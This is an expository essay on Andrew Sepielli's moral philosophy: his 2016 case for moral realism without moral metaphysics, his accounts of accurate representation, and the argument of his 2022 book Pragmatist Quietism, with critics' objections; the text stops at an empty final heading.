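# Andrew Sepielli's "Moral Realism without Moral Metaphysics" and his quietism about ethics

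## What question does the paper ask, and is its answer quietist?

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies the status of moral judgments. A normative ethicist asks whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, while a metaethicist asks whether someone who judges it wrong is describing a fact, voicing an attitude, or making some kind of mistake. Moral realists hold that such judgments describe the world and that some of them are true. Many philosophers think realists must therefore explain what moral properties such as wrongness are and how they relate to the properties that the sciences study. That inquiry is called moral metaphysics.

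Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto known for his work on how to act when unsure what morality requires, thinks moral realists can do without moral metaphysics. In *Moral Realism Without Moral Metaphysics* (2016), he argues that a moral judgment can represent the world accurately even if moral properties play no part in explaining why it is accurate. The paper is a chapter in Volume Eleven of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, edited by Russ Shafer-Landau and published by Oxford University Press. PhilPeople's *Andrew Sepielli* page lists the page range as 265 to 292. A second entry on that page places the chapter in Volume Four (2009), apparently through confusion with his paper "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do", which did appear in that volume.

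### The Representation Claim

Sepielli starts from what he calls the Representation Claim, the thesis that it is metaphysically possible for someone who thinks a thought like "A is morally wrong" to represent the world accurately in thinking it. The thesis is modest because it doesn't specify which acts are wrong, so a person could accept it while having no idea what morality requires. Sepielli uses it to sort metaethical theories, first by whether their defenders accept it and then by how they explain it.

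An error theorist says that when we think an act is wrong, we try to describe the world and fail, because we attribute wrongness to the act and nothing has wrongness. Sepielli counts her as rejecting the Representation Claim, which is slightly too quick. If wrongness just happens to be missing from our world, thoughts about it might still be accurate in another possible world. To reject the claim, she needs the stronger view that nothing could have wrongness, though error theorists who find the idea of wrongness incoherent or bizarre will probably hold that anyway.

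The non-cognitivist also rejects the claim, but she holds that the thought's function is not to represent anything. Thinking that breaking this promise is wrong is, roughly, being against breaking it, and being against something is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Constitutivists try to draw moral conclusions from what it is to be an agent, or to take part in discussion with others. Some of them are realists. Others agree with non-cognitivists about representation but deny that this matters much. Sepielli places Jürgen Habermas and, less confidently, Christine Korsgaard in this second group. On their view, anyone who acts, or who argues with others about what to do, is thereby committed to standards that rule out breaking this promise. That commitment supplies all the objectivity worth caring about, whether or not the thought that breaking it is wrong matches anything in the world.

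Traditional realists accept the Representation Claim and explain it with moral properties. On their view, the thought is accurate because breaking this promise has the property of being wrong. They disagree about what kind of property that is. A naturalist might say that being wrong is the same thing as causing more suffering than some available alternative, and that breaking this promise does so. A non-naturalist says that the act's wrongness is neither identical with a natural property nor reducible to one.

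The usual traditional-realist explanation has two parts, a theory of the properties that make moral propositions true and a theory of how beliefs come to have those propositions as their content. Sepielli points out that moral properties could enter the explanation elsewhere. A realist might say that our concept of wrongness picks out whatever property causally regulates our use of it, and that we apply the concept correctly when the act has that property. Sepielli counts this as traditional realism too, because moral properties are still part of the explanation, and it doesn't matter where in the theory they appear.

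Quietists also accept the Representation Claim. If someone asks a quietist why the thought is accurate, she will answer that breaking this promise *is* wrong. She may say much more about trust or the friend who was counting on the promise. But she offers no general explanation from outside morality of how moral thoughts can be accurate, and she may try to talk the questioner out of wanting one.

### The placement problem

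The main reason a realist would want to avoid a theory of moral properties is the placement problem, for which Sepielli refers readers to the philosopher Frank Jackson. Science describes a world of particles, organisms, brains and so on. An observer of the broken promise could record the words the two friends exchanged, the missed appointment and the disappointment afterwards, but none of these is the wrongness of the act. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, critics say the realist must explain what moral properties are like, how they fit into the world that science describes, how we "reach out to them" in thought and language, and how they can influence us so that we come to know of them.

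Naturalists have an easier time with placement, because they take wrongness to be a natural property we already recognise under another name. Their difficulty is making that identification believable. David Enoch, whose *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) is a leading defence of non-naturalism, objects that normative thoughts "are so different from natural ones". In his 2012 review of the book, Sepielli called Enoch's treatment of naturalism incomplete, because a naturalist might reach her reduction partly through substantive moral theorising and could then expect the two kinds of thought to look different.

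The non-naturalist keeps the difference but faces other objections, which Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, groups under queerness, parsimony and supervenience. Irreducible moral properties would be unlike anything else we know of, and they add to the things we have to believe in. Supervenience is the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. If breaking this promise is wrong and breaking that one is not, there must be some natural difference between the cases. A naturalist can explain this easily, but a non-naturalist has to say why properties of two separate kinds are connected without exception. As Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh notes, Enoch himself grants that this "serious metaphysical worry" makes his theory somewhat less plausible, although he thinks the theory survives.

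Some philosophers understandably want to avoid metaphysical questions about morality. Derek Parfit, for example, held that there are irreducibly normative truths but that no part of reality makes them true, so they raise no difficult questions about what exists. This can look like assuming the conclusion. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh borrows the term "ontological cheating" for the suspected offence of accepting a claim as true while refusing to accept the things that seem necessary to make it true.

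Sepielli, too, wants to dissolve the placement problem, and he says openly that he would like people to take moral metaphysics less seriously. But he recognizes that many philosophers will not let a realist set the problem aside without justification. In the 2016 paper, he tries to "earn the right" to say little about moral properties by saying a good deal about representation.

### Explanations from inside and outside ethics

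The plan depends on a distinction between two kinds of explanation, which Sepielli defines most clearly in *Pragmatism and Metaethics*, a handbook chapter from 2017. A domain-external explanation of why a belief is correct appeals to something beyond the facts within the domain that the belief is about. "The thought that breaking this promise is wrong is accurate because breaking this promise is wrong" is not domain-external, since it explains the accuracy of a moral belief with a moral claim. Neither is "it is accurate because virtuous people regard breaking this promise as wrong", since nobody can pick out the virtuous people without making moral judgments.

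Sepielli considers both domain-external explanations and domain-general ones, which would explain in the same way why beliefs about wrongness, giraffes and numbers are correct. He needs the second notion because some beliefs are themselves about correctness. An explanation of why those beliefs are correct could not come from wholly outside their subject, but it might still come from a theory that covers beliefs of every sort.

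Internal explanations need not be short or trivial. A complete utilitarian theory, on which an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being, would specify exactly which thoughts about promises are accurate. It would still be internal, because to assert the theory is to make a moral judgment. Sepielli calls the philosopher who answers in this way a "brazen quietist". He adds that the label would still apply if she avoided predicates and exclaimed "It's wronging here!", or silently pointed at a series of broken promises, because she would still be expressing her moral views.

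Sepielli extends the point to some ambitious theories of meaning that do not look quietist. Inferentialists explain the meaning of a term by the inferences that speakers may properly make with it. Such a theory may explain why a person who thinks that breaking any promise is wrong ought to conclude that breaking this one is wrong. It explains how accuracy passes from one thought to another. On his reading, it does not settle what makes the first thought accurate, so a philosopher can have a rich account of moral reasoning and remain a quietist about the Representation Claim.

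By itself, "the act has the property of being wrong" adds nothing to "the act is wrong", and a quietist can say it too. The traditional realist offers an explanation from outside ethics only by adding a theory of what the property is, usually with an account of how our thoughts come to be about it. Her answer therefore depends entirely on moral metaphysics, which is the part Sepielli proposes to remove.

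### Reversing the order of explanation

Sepielli's position is neutral realism, so called because it takes no side between naturalism and non-naturalism. He agrees with the traditional realist that breaking a particular promise has the property of being wrong if and only if the thought that it is wrong is accurate. They disagree about whether the act's having that property explains the thought's accuracy, or the reverse.

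The traditional realist starts with the act's property of being wrong. Because the act has this property, the proposition that it is wrong is true, and a person who believes the proposition represents the world accurately. Sepielli starts instead with a general theory of when a mind represents the world accurately. If the thought that breaking this promise is wrong meets the theory's conditions, then the proposition is true, and so the act has the property of being wrong, in the only sense of "property" he thinks we need. Claims about properties come last, and he "reads them off" claims about truth. He sketches two theories of representation that could fill the first step, one built on successful action and the other on states such as seeing or picturing a scene, and neither mentions moral properties.

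Like the quietist, then, Sepielli has no theory of what wrongness is like, and feels no pressure to find a place for it among the things that science describes or to specify the metaphysical link that makes moral properties supervene on natural ones. But the quietist is, in Sepielli's phrase, "a deflationist all the way down", meaning that she has no substantial theory of accurate representation either. Sepielli offers one from outside ethics and means it to apply to moral thoughts. If it works, he can answer the charge of cheating in a way that she cannot, because he can say what the accuracy of a moral thought consists in without first assuming that anything is wrong.

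*Pragmatism and Metaethics* gives a way to measure the distance between the two views. Sepielli there describes an "archetypal realist" who has four commitments:

- The philosopher's main concern with a belief is whether it is correct, as opposed to pleasant or useful in some other way.
- There is a domain-external or domain-general explanation of its correctness.
- That explanation appeals to a relation between the mind and the world.
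- The world contains parts that match the parts of the sentence, so that "breaking this promise is wrong" needs an act to match its subject and a property to match its predicate.

Sepielli then removes the commitments one at a time, starting from the bottom of the list. Removing the matching parts leaves the kind of view he defended in 2016, and he cites that paper there. He reaches quietism only after he also gives up the relation between mind and world and the explanation from outside. By this count, neutral realism is much closer to ordinary realism than its opposition to metaphysics suggests.

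### A pitch to people who disagree with him

"Moral Realism without Moral Metaphysics" is neither an early statement of Sepielli's quietism nor the place where he converted to it, though readers who know his later book, *Pragmatist Quietism* (2022), will naturally expect one or the other from the title. On the first page he describes his explanation as "non-quietistic", and in the next paragraph he says that he offers it "despite being more of a quietist myself".

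It is odd but coherent for a quietist to offer an explanation of the accuracy of moral thoughts from outside ethics. Sepielli thinks such an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethics to be as objective as we should want it to be. Many other philosophers think ethics depends on one, and many of those assume that it would have to mention moral properties. He wrote the paper for them, calling it "a pitch to the non-quietists out there". He argues, in effect, that if you insist on vindicating ethics from outside, you can do it without moral metaphysics. Someone who sees no need for such a vindication can still defend that claim, and Sepielli has little to lose if the argument fails, since his confidence in ethics never depended on it.

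Sepielli changed his mind about quietism before the paper came out in 2016. In the 2012 review, he reported that Enoch's arguments had persuaded him that quietism was mistaken. But the same review already contains the reversal central to the paper's neutral realism. Defending expressivists (who explain moral language by the attitudes it expresses) against Enoch, he suggested that they could infer that an act is wrong from the fact that disapproving of it is proper, rather than the other way round.

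His leaning in 2016 may also have been weaker than the later book makes it seem. In that book's introduction, Sepielli (2022) says he is writing for readers who are where he was "some years ago", attracted to something like quietism but unable to see exactly how it might work. He doesn't say when that was, though the description would fit him well in 2016. By 2022 he had gone further and denied that ethics can be vindicated from outside at all.

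## How could a moral judgment be accurate if moral properties explain nothing?

In both of his accounts of accurate representation, Sepielli rejects the assumption, shared by traditional realists and error theorists, that to think an act wrong is to ascribe a property to it. He argues that if ordinary thinkers don't posit a property when they judge an act wrong, philosophers needn't posit one to explain why the judgment is correct. Both accounts draw on familiar ideas in the philosophy of mind.

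### Accuracy as a basis for successful action

The simpler account, from the classical pragmatists William James and John Dewey, treats a representation as a general-purpose tool for getting around in the world. A representation is accurate if people can base successful actions on it. In 1990 Jamie Whyte gave a stricter version, part of a programme known as "success semantics". He defined a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that, whenever the belief and a desire together cause an action, the action fulfils the desire.

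Sepielli points out that many things help people act successfully without representing anything, such as happiness, a rich uncle or the song "Eye of the Tiger". Inaccurate representations sometimes help too. He suggests that accurate representations differ from all of these because they help systematically, in three ways. First, people base their actions on them, as a walker does with a map, whereas a rich uncle might help in many unrelated ways. Second, they serve many purposes. A map of a country helps people get anywhere in it, while a list of turnings helps only those going to one destination. Third, they work reliably across circumstances. Newton's physics is accurate enough to get Sepielli home from work, but relying on it might make him fail to land a satellite on Mercury.

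A traditional realist will suspect that wrongness still explains something, because when people succeed by relying on the thought that an act is wrong, they seem to succeed because the act is wrong. Sepielli accepts that the thought systematically yields success if and only if the act is wrong, but he doubts that the wrongness must explain the success. When actions based on thoughts about numbers succeed, we can explain the success by citing the objects counted, without mentioning numbers. More importantly, he thinks he owes only an account of what success consists in, and that what causes it is a separate question he can take up later.

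One answer is that an action succeeds when it fulfils the agent's desires, whatever they are. Sepielli's example is Zelda, who acts like a jerk at parties. Someone who knows this can avoid her, bring her along to spoil an enemy's snobbish gathering, stay late to watch the trouble she causes, or keep her company because everyone else will have left. The same evaluative belief serves all these aims, just as knowing where a table is is useful whether you want to avoid it or put food on it.

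He makes the same point in *Pragmatism and Metaethics* with a case from Nicholas Sturgeon, who argued that moral features can explain events. Selim Woodworth was a midshipman who led an unsuccessful mission to rescue the Donner Party. One historian called him "no damned good", and Sepielli observes that anyone who had realised this beforehand could have seen the failure coming and taken steps to prevent it. The moral judgment can be accurate even if, as a critic might reply, a neutral description of Woodworth's psychology, or Zelda's, would have served equally well. We could also get around a room by thinking of particles arranged like a table, and that doesn't make thoughts about tables inaccurate.

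If fulfilling a desire just means making its content true, the appeal to desire explains true beliefs by means of other truths. Sepielli imagines someone who wants her water not to escape, believes there is a hole in one bucket, and succeeds by using another. If she succeeds because it is true that the water doesn't escape, the explanation avoids the metaphysics of holes only by taking on the metaphysics of water and escaping. He therefore prefers to understand the contents of desires non-conceptually, so that a person who wants a table still gets what she wants even if, strictly speaking, there are only particles.

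His other reading of success doesn't involve desires. Michael Brownstein and Alex Madva describe how people act automatically to relieve "felt tensions", bodily feelings of attraction or repulsion that move them back towards equilibrium with their surroundings. Sepielli suggests that an action might count as successful if it moves us away from such tensions over the long term. Some tensions are social, like the one a passenger eases by shifting to make room for the person in the next seat. It is also more plausible that all responsible agents share the conditions of tension and equilibrium than that they share their desires, which might help explain how moral norms could apply to everyone. He admits that the proposal has obvious problems to avoid but doesn't list them. One is surely that people can feel at ease with each other in a cruel community.

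The account so far doesn't distinguish judging that an act is wrong from merely sensing one's surroundings. Sepielli identifies conceptual thought by the discriminations a thinker can make in acting on it. He and his baby daughter can both act on what they see of a mobile phone, which she mostly puts in her mouth, but only he treats it differently from other phones and from things that aren't phones. He also mentions Gareth Evans's test, which requires that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. He argues that neither criterion relies on the idea of ascribing a property.

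### When the moral belief adds nothing

The Zelda example suits this account because calling her a jerk conveys information about how she will behave. Fundamental moral questions are harder for the account to handle. Suppose someone already believes that an act maximises expected well-being and knows every other non-moral fact about it. If she now concludes that the act is right, she may act differently, but she doesn't seem any better able to fulfil her desires in general. As Sepielli puts the objection, the new belief changes her direction without adding to her mental map.

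Sepielli replies with the example of a shop at Bathurst and College in Toronto. He already believes that it sells coffee, pastries and little else, and that people work on laptops at its tables. Adding the thought that there is a coffee shop on the corner neither helps nor hurts him. Nobody would infer from this that thoughts about coffee shops can't be accurate, so the objector shouldn't infer the same about thoughts of rightness.

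The reply defeats that inference, but it seems to secure less than most realists want. The term "coffee shop" is useful to people who haven't seen the place, and "right" can be useful in the same way to someone who hasn't heard the details of an act, but what she learns depends on the speaker's moral theory. She learns from a utilitarian that the act probably does the most good, and from someone who thinks promises are sacred that it breaks no promises. Both speakers can use the word consistently and guide their actions by it equally successfully. When they know all the same facts about an act and still disagree over whether it is right, success in action gives no reason to prefer either judgment.

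Sepielli notices that we shrug off disputes about what counts as a coffee shop but take disputes about utilitarianism seriously. In *Pragmatism and Metaethics*, he is inclined to think that when people already know the non-moral facts, no answer to a fundamental moral question can be vindicated from outside ethics, because no answer makes us better able to predict or control the world. He is defending the quietism that he set aside in the 2016 paper. Still, if he is right, the account based on successful action covers judgments like the one about Zelda but fails for the questions that divide moral theorists.

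### From accurate pictures to accurate beliefs

Sepielli's other account begins with states such as seeing, hearing and imagining, which can be accurate without applying concepts to what they represent. A belief is accurate only "by courtesy", because it can lead a thinker from some accurate states of this kind to others. He finds precedents in James and in W. V. O. Quine, who described physical objects as "convenient intermediaries" that we posit to predict experience.

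Sepielli illustrates the idea with two physicists, an Aristotelian and a post-Newtonian, who watch a ball travel round a banked curve. Both see it accurately, and each then pictures what will happen when the ball leaves the curve. The Aristotelian applies his theory and imagines the ball continuing on a curved path, while the post-Newtonian imagines it going straight, which it does. Everyone agrees that the post-Newtonian has the better theory. On this account, it is better because it led from an accurate experience to an accurate image, whereas the Aristotelian's led from an equally accurate experience to an inaccurate one.

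One good prediction isn't enough to make a belief true, so Sepielli adds conditions. A true belief must preserve accuracy across many contexts, including those in which instruments reveal very small things. Otherwise Newton's theory would count as true. The images the belief leads to must also be rich in information, since vague images are easier to get right. A black-and-white picture, for instance, is accurate in more circumstances than a colour one. And because beliefs lead to these images in combination, the truth of each depends on what it contributes to the collections it belongs to.

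This account avoids properties only if the experiences at both ends of the chain avoid them too. Sepielli relies on Jerry Fodor, who argued that pictures and picture-like mental states have no logical form. Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, explains Fodor's principle that the parts of a picture are pictures of parts of what it shows. The sentence "Judas is an apostle" divides into a name and a predicate, but however Leonardo's *Last Supper* is cut up, no piece is a predicate. A photograph of three giraffes also shows a family of giraffes and an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. A camera can take the photograph without concepts, but we need them to describe it in any of these ways.

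Sepielli applies the point to morality. If a book reports that Caligula did "an evil deed", an error theorist will object to the word "evil", and a metaphysician who doesn't believe in actions will object to "deed". But both could agree that a painting of the same event is accurate.

Several philosophers would resist the further step from "pictures contain no predicates" to "pictures represent no properties". Block, in *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, describes Tyler Burge's view that a percept is map-like but has an element that represents an attribute, so its content could be written as "That F". Burge allows that perception and conceptual thought may represent the same attributes. Replying to Fodor in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck agrees that mental maps and visual experiences lack the structure of sentences but still speaks of the properties they represent.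 Relying on Fodor is also awkward because he allowed picture-like states only in early perceptual processing, before consciousness, which would exclude what the physicists see and imagine. Balog finds his reason for the restriction inconclusive, though she adds that nobody has explained what the "parts" of a mental picture are.

Sepielli could answer that we derive our claims about the properties we see from accurate vision. He would then need a theory of accurate vision that doesn't start from those properties. He deliberately leaves this open in the 2016 paper, suggesting only that what an experience is like for the person who has it probably helps determine when it is accurate.

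### What makes anger accurate?

Sepielli proposes that moral thoughts often end in emotions rather than predictions. He imagines being at a football game where a drunk man behind him is screaming profanities at the players. He sees and hears the man, thinks "This man is screaming profanities" and then "This is wrong", and becomes angry. If his anger is an accurate non-conceptual representation, the thought "This is wrong" is accurate because it helped lead him from one accurate representation, his perception of the man, to another. The thought need not make anyone angry, as long as it could play this role.

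The proposal might also answer the complaint that moral beliefs add nothing once we know the non-moral facts. In *Pragmatism and Metaethics*, Sepielli suggests that moral thoughts are uniquely suited to guiding our emotions. If so, moral beliefs could do something that other beliefs couldn't, even for someone who knew all the non-moral facts.

The argument now depends on what makes the anger accurate. The obvious answer is that the man's behaviour is wrong, but then wrongness explains the accuracy of the anger and so, indirectly, the accuracy of the moral thought.

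Sepielli cites Christine Tappolet and York Gunther for the view that emotions represent the world non-conceptually, but neither seems to give him what he needs. Tappolet argues in *Emotions Inside Out* that a person can fear a bull without having the concept of the fearsome, and that fear, like colour vision, registers finer differences than our concepts do. But on her view fear still represents the bull *as fearsome*, and emotions generally are representations "of evaluative features". An emotion's accuracy therefore depends on values even if it doesn't depend on concepts. Tappolet applies her arguments to anger, which she counts as a basic emotion, but leaves open whether they extend to indignation, which may be a better name for what the onlooker feels.

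Gunther, in *Nonconceptuality and the Emotions*, holds that emotions have "propriety conditions" instead of truth conditions. This might mean that anger doesn't represent wrongness, but we must still say when anger at a shouting fan is proper, and that looks like a moral question. If we answer it with a moral judgment, we explain accuracy from within ethics, as a quietist would. Gunther also thinks emotions may presuppose concepts. For example, William wouldn't be angry that Gertrude skipped class unless he believed that she had.

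Other philosophers face the same difficulty. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, compares the dominant view, on which being angry with someone means representing him as having wronged you, with a newer view that locates the wronging in how you represent him. Defenders of both views still tie an emotion's correctness to a value property of its object. Milona (2021) quotes a similar case from Sabine Döring, who says that when we feel indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler, the punishment seems to us to be in fact unjust.

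The Caligula painting helped Sepielli because an error theorist could call it accurate without giving up her theory. He doesn't check whether she could say the same of anger. She could agree that the football fan is drunk, loud and upsetting people, but she would presumably deny that anger at him gets anything *further* right. If anger can be accurate in a sense she accepts, it is hard to see how its accuracy could make "This is wrong" accurate. If it can be accurate only in a sense she rejects, Sepielli must explain that sense without appealing to wrongness or making a moral judgment.

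Sepielli may be able to do so, and he presents the account as a sketch. He also grants that appealing to emotions whose content includes ethical concepts would not be a promising way to vindicate ethics from outside. Appealing to emotions that represent ethical values without concepts seems no more promising. Until he has a theory of what makes anger accurate, the account shows how a moral thought could inherit accuracy from an emotion, but not how the emotion itself could be accurate.

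### From accurate states to moral properties

Suppose that one of the accounts can be made to work. Sepielli then derives moral truths and properties from it. For "Breaking this promise is wrong", the derivation runs as follows:

1. The sentence expresses the belief that breaking this promise is wrong.
2. The sentence is true if and only if that belief is accurate, and it is true *because* the belief is accurate.
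3. The proposition that breaking this promise is wrong is true if and only if the belief is accurate, or the sentences that express it, in any language, are true.
4. Breaking this promise has the property of being wrong if and only if the proposition is true.

Only the second step contains a claim about which side explains the other. A traditional realist could accept the third and fourth steps as they stand, so the derivation shows only how one could put properties last in the order of explanation. The reasons for doing so have to come from the theories of representation.

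Because it starts from states of mind, the procedure is a form of expressivism. Expressivists have struggled to say why "Breaking this promise is wrong" and "Breaking this promise is not wrong" are inconsistent. If the first sentence expresses opposition and the second expresses tolerance, they must explain why accepting both is a *logical* mistake and not just an uncomfortable state of mind. They must also distinguish "Breaking it is not wrong" from "Not breaking it is wrong", which conflict with the original sentence in different ways. Sepielli can give the ordinary answer that inconsistent sentences cannot be true together, which he says is because the beliefs they express cannot both be accurate.

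That is an improvement, though he still has to show that his theories never count both beliefs as accurate. This may be difficult if moral beliefs are accurate because of their connection to emotions. Gunther points out that emotions are hard to negate. When someone angrily asks whether Gertrude has skipped class again, damn her, a person who replies that she has *not* skipped class, damn her, only sounds irritated himself and doesn't express the opposite emotion. So if the belief that an act is wrong leads to accurate anger, it isn't clear what the belief that the act is not wrong should lead to. It could lead to calm, but calm may not represent anything.

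Sepielli's theory has a clearer advantage with a predicate that Jamie Dreier invented. Dreier stipulates that "Bob is hiyo" means "Hi, Bob!" Minimalists, who set a low bar for calling a sentence true or false, seem forced to accept that "Bob is hiyo" could be true and that there could be a property of being hiyo. Sepielli can say that the sentence is neither true nor false because the state it expresses isn't representational on either of his accounts. Nobody can use a greeting as a map, and greeting Bob doesn't take anyone from one accurate experience to another.

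### Is accuracy itself a property?

Sepielli explains the accuracy of moral thoughts in terms of successful actions and veridical experiences, but success and veridicality look like properties too. Simon Blackburn, following unpublished work by Robert Kraut, calls this the "No Exit" problem. Minds are part of the world, so a philosopher who switches from talking about wrongness to talking about accurate minds seems to face the same metaphysical questions about a different subject.

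Sepielli considers four replies, which apply the familiar metaethical positions to thoughts about representation. A neutral realist about ethics could accept a traditional realist theory of accuracy, which explains accuracy by appeal to the property of being accurate. This should satisfy anyone who finds moral properties especially mysterious, though Sepielli would prefer not to give *any* properties an explanatory role. She could also be a quietist about accuracy, saying in detail when experiences are veridical but refusing to vindicate those claims from outside. Or she could be a non-cognitivist and deny that calling a thought accurate represents anything, an option he includes mainly for completeness.

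Finally, she could apply neutral realism to itself. The belief that accurate beliefs are those that lead to accurate experiences would then be accurate if it leads to accurate experiences itself. Opponents are unlikely to be impressed that the theory passes its own test but, as Sepielli points out, this reply can reassure anyone who doubts the theory because they suspect it would fail.

Sepielli then argues that traditional realists face the same choices. Suppose a realist says that "Murder is wrong" is true because murder has the property of being wrong. We can ask what makes her explanation true, and what makes it true that murder has that property. She might appeal to a further property, that of having the property of being wrong. She might instead decline to explain further, which Sepielli would count as quietism, or borrow his theory. He claims that anyone who tries to vindicate ethics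 from outside will have to choose from roughly the same list, though he doesn't think this refutes the realist.

This seems enough to show that No Exit is not a special problem for neutral realism, although the parallel is less exact than Sepielli suggests. A traditional realist can say that "murder is wrong" and "murder has the property of being wrong" state the same fact, and that this fact makes both true. She then needs no further property of having that property, and only has to defend her general theory of truth.

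The four replies are not equally good for Sepielli. If a neutral realist becomes a quietist about accuracy, a quietist about ethics will ask why she couldn't have just been a quietist about ethics. A traditional realist theory of accuracy avoids that question, and it may be reasonable to ask the readers he has in mind to accept one. People who can't see where wrongness fits into the world that science describes are often untroubled by the idea that a mental image matches a scene, though they have less reason to be comfortable with the idea that anger matches a football fan's behaviour.

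## How does the 2022 book defend quietism, and what have critics said?

In the 2016 paper, Sepielli faced the objection that fundamental moral conclusions don't help anyone get around in the world. His coffee-shop reply granted that they may not, but held that they could still be accurate. In *Pragmatist Quietism*, he bases his case on the same observation. He argues that if deciding whether utilitarianism is true would leave us no better at predicting or controlling anything, then nothing outside ethics can help us decide it.

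Sepielli had already taken this position in *Pragmatism and Metaethics*, which came out between the two. The quietist he describes there can explain why sadism is wrong by citing the badness of pain and what we owe to others. If someone then asks what makes these judgments correct, and doesn't allow further moral judgments in reply, she answers that nothing does.

### What other quietists left unexplained

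Sepielli (2022) names ten other philosophers who hold quietism, including Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon. He agrees with their conclusion but thinks none of them has explained how it could be true.

Parfit, who denied that any part of reality makes moral truths true, said that moral features exist only in a "non-ontological" sense. He gave examples of other things that exist in this sense and added that they are not in space and time. Sepielli asks whether anything makes such truths true, how there can be truths if nothing does, and why morality should differ from other subjects in this respect. Scanlon held that each domain, such as physics, mathematics or ethics, has standards that settle what is true in it, provided the results don't conflict with those of another domain. Sepielli objects that Scanlon never explains why truth should work domain by domain.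 He cites a similar criticism from David Enoch and Tristram McPherson, who say that Scanlon has a "negative program", which holds that moral claims carry no commitments that need special defence, but little of a positive one.

Sepielli wrote the book to supply the positive part of the case for quietism. In his interview with Richard Marshall, *Pragmatist Quietism in Meta-Ethics*, he says the most lethal argument against quietism is that no comprehensive philosophical worldview has room for it, so it amounts to "special pleading for ethics".

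### Deep and superficial disputes

Sepielli starts with how beliefs function in people's minds, which he thinks we can observe without philosophical theory. He calls a dispute deep if the conclusions people reach in it affect their non-conceptual representations, such as what they picture or expect to see, and guide their actions as a map does. Otherwise he calls it superficial, by which he doesn't mean unimportant. In the interview he gives examples of both kinds from inside and outside ethics.

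Two people who disagree about whether there are any socks in a drawer are having a deep dispute. The one who thinks there are socks will expect to see them when she opens the drawer, and her belief is useful whether she wants to wear them, pack them or throw them out.

William James provides the standard example of a superficial dispute. Two hikers see a man chasing a squirrel around a tree and argue about whether he is also going around the squirrel. Their answer makes no difference to where they expect to see the man and the squirrel.

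Some ethical disputes are deep. Suppose two friends are deciding where to have a drink. One warns that a certain bar will be "filled with assholes" because a radio station is holding a promotion there, and the other replies that the promotion is next week. Their conclusion will affect what they expect to find at the bar. A critic might say that they disagree only about a date, since they seem to agree about who deserves the insult. That wouldn't trouble Sepielli much, because he classifies disputes by how their conclusions affect the people who accept them.

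Sepielli considers the dispute about whether utilitarianism is true superficial, because a utilitarian and her critic can agree about how much happiness an act will produce and about everything else they would see if someone did it. In his *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism*, he treats the question of whether to push a man in front of a trolley as superficial too. The answer affects what people do, but he distinguishes influencing action directly from guiding it as a map does. A map shows where things are, and the traveller still has to choose a destination, whereas the conclusion that you ought to push the man moves you to push him.

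Whether a question is deep also depends on who is asking it. The question of Selim Woodworth's character is deep for someone deciding whether to put him in charge of a rescue party, but superficial for someone who already knows everything else about him.

Sepielli uses the distinction between deep and superficial disputes to explain why so many people doubt that ethics has right answers. When we ask whether a subject like zoology has them, we think of its deep disputes and ignore superficial ones, such as those about going around squirrels. In ethics, the superficial disputes hold our attention because they affect what we do and feel. We therefore mistake them for disputes like the one about socks, and when they lack the usual signs of a right answer, we "hold it against" ethics as a whole. If he is correct, sceptics can no longer say that only they can explain why ethics looks like a matter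 of opinion. They could still accept his explanation and maintain that ethics is a matter of opinion.

### The argument for quietism

Sepielli's central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disputes in normative ethics, such as the one about utilitarianism, are superficial.
2. Superficial disputes offer no truthy values.
3. Metaphysics, theories of meaning and the like could bear on which view to accept only by bearing on the truthy value of accepting it.
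4. So they have no bearing on which view to accept in normative ethics.

Sepielli uses the term "truthy values" for three benefits that we usually associate with true belief. A belief has predictive value if it helps us anticipate experience, and general practical value if it guides successful action, as a map does. It has representational value if it mirrors the world, whatever else it does for us. A true belief about the socks has all three. Neither hiker gains any of them by taking a side in the argument about the squirrel, and he thinks the same is true of utilitarians and their critics.

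Sepielli first presents a simpler version of the argument, on which normative ethics is "non-substantive", so its conclusions don't represent the world at all. He gives it up for several reasons. Calling a dispute non-substantive seems to imply that it has no right answer. Disputes about what is substantive are themselves superficial, so the argument might undermine itself. And whether a dispute is substantive is a question for metaphysics or the philosophy of language, so ethics would be independent of those subjects only because of a result in one of them. By talking about values instead, he can say that a moral belief is good in one way and not in another, just as a basketball player can be a terrific passer and a terrible shooter.

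The second premise is the most open to challenge, because of what it says about representational value. Almost by definition, a superficial dispute offers no predictive or general practical value, but one side could still represent the world more accurately than the other. A non-naturalist can say that if utilitarianism is true, its believers are right about an irreducibly moral part of reality, even though they don't expect to observe anything that its opponents don't. She can agree that the hikers arguing about the squirrel have nothing of this kind to get right, and say that ethics differs from their dispute in this respect. In a later chapter, Sepielli considers what would follow if he were wrong about representational value in particular.

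Sepielli's 2016 suggestion that anger might represent the world non-conceptually also causes a problem for his quietism. If emotions do this, then moral beliefs affect our non-conceptual representations even when we already know all the other facts, and the dispute about utilitarianism may be deep. To defend quietism, he seems to need to deny that emotions represent the world non-conceptually, so a reader could hardly accept both the book's argument and the version of neutral realism built on emotions.

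If the argument works, it also rules out some familiar ways of arguing within ethics. Some naturalists favour utilitarianism, or a theory that bases reasons on desires, because it allows the neatest reduction of moral properties to natural ones. Elizabeth Anscombe seems to have rejected consequentialism largely because she thought the moral "ought" lacked any real sense. Sepielli thinks neither consideration should influence anyone's moral views. The same reasoning applies to theories of representation like the two he sketched in 2016.

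Expressivists also want to keep metaphysics out of ethics, but they do it by saying that a moral judgment is a practical state of mind, such as a plan or an attitude. Sepielli can say that it is an ordinary belief, because his argument concerns the kind of dispute in which people form it. He thinks this gives him an advantage in metaethics. Even if "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, "there is a property of being wrong" doesn't seem to, and the expressivist still has to say whether it is true. Sepielli's grounds for saying that ethical disputes lack truthy value also apply to disputes about moral properties.

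### Why there are still right answers

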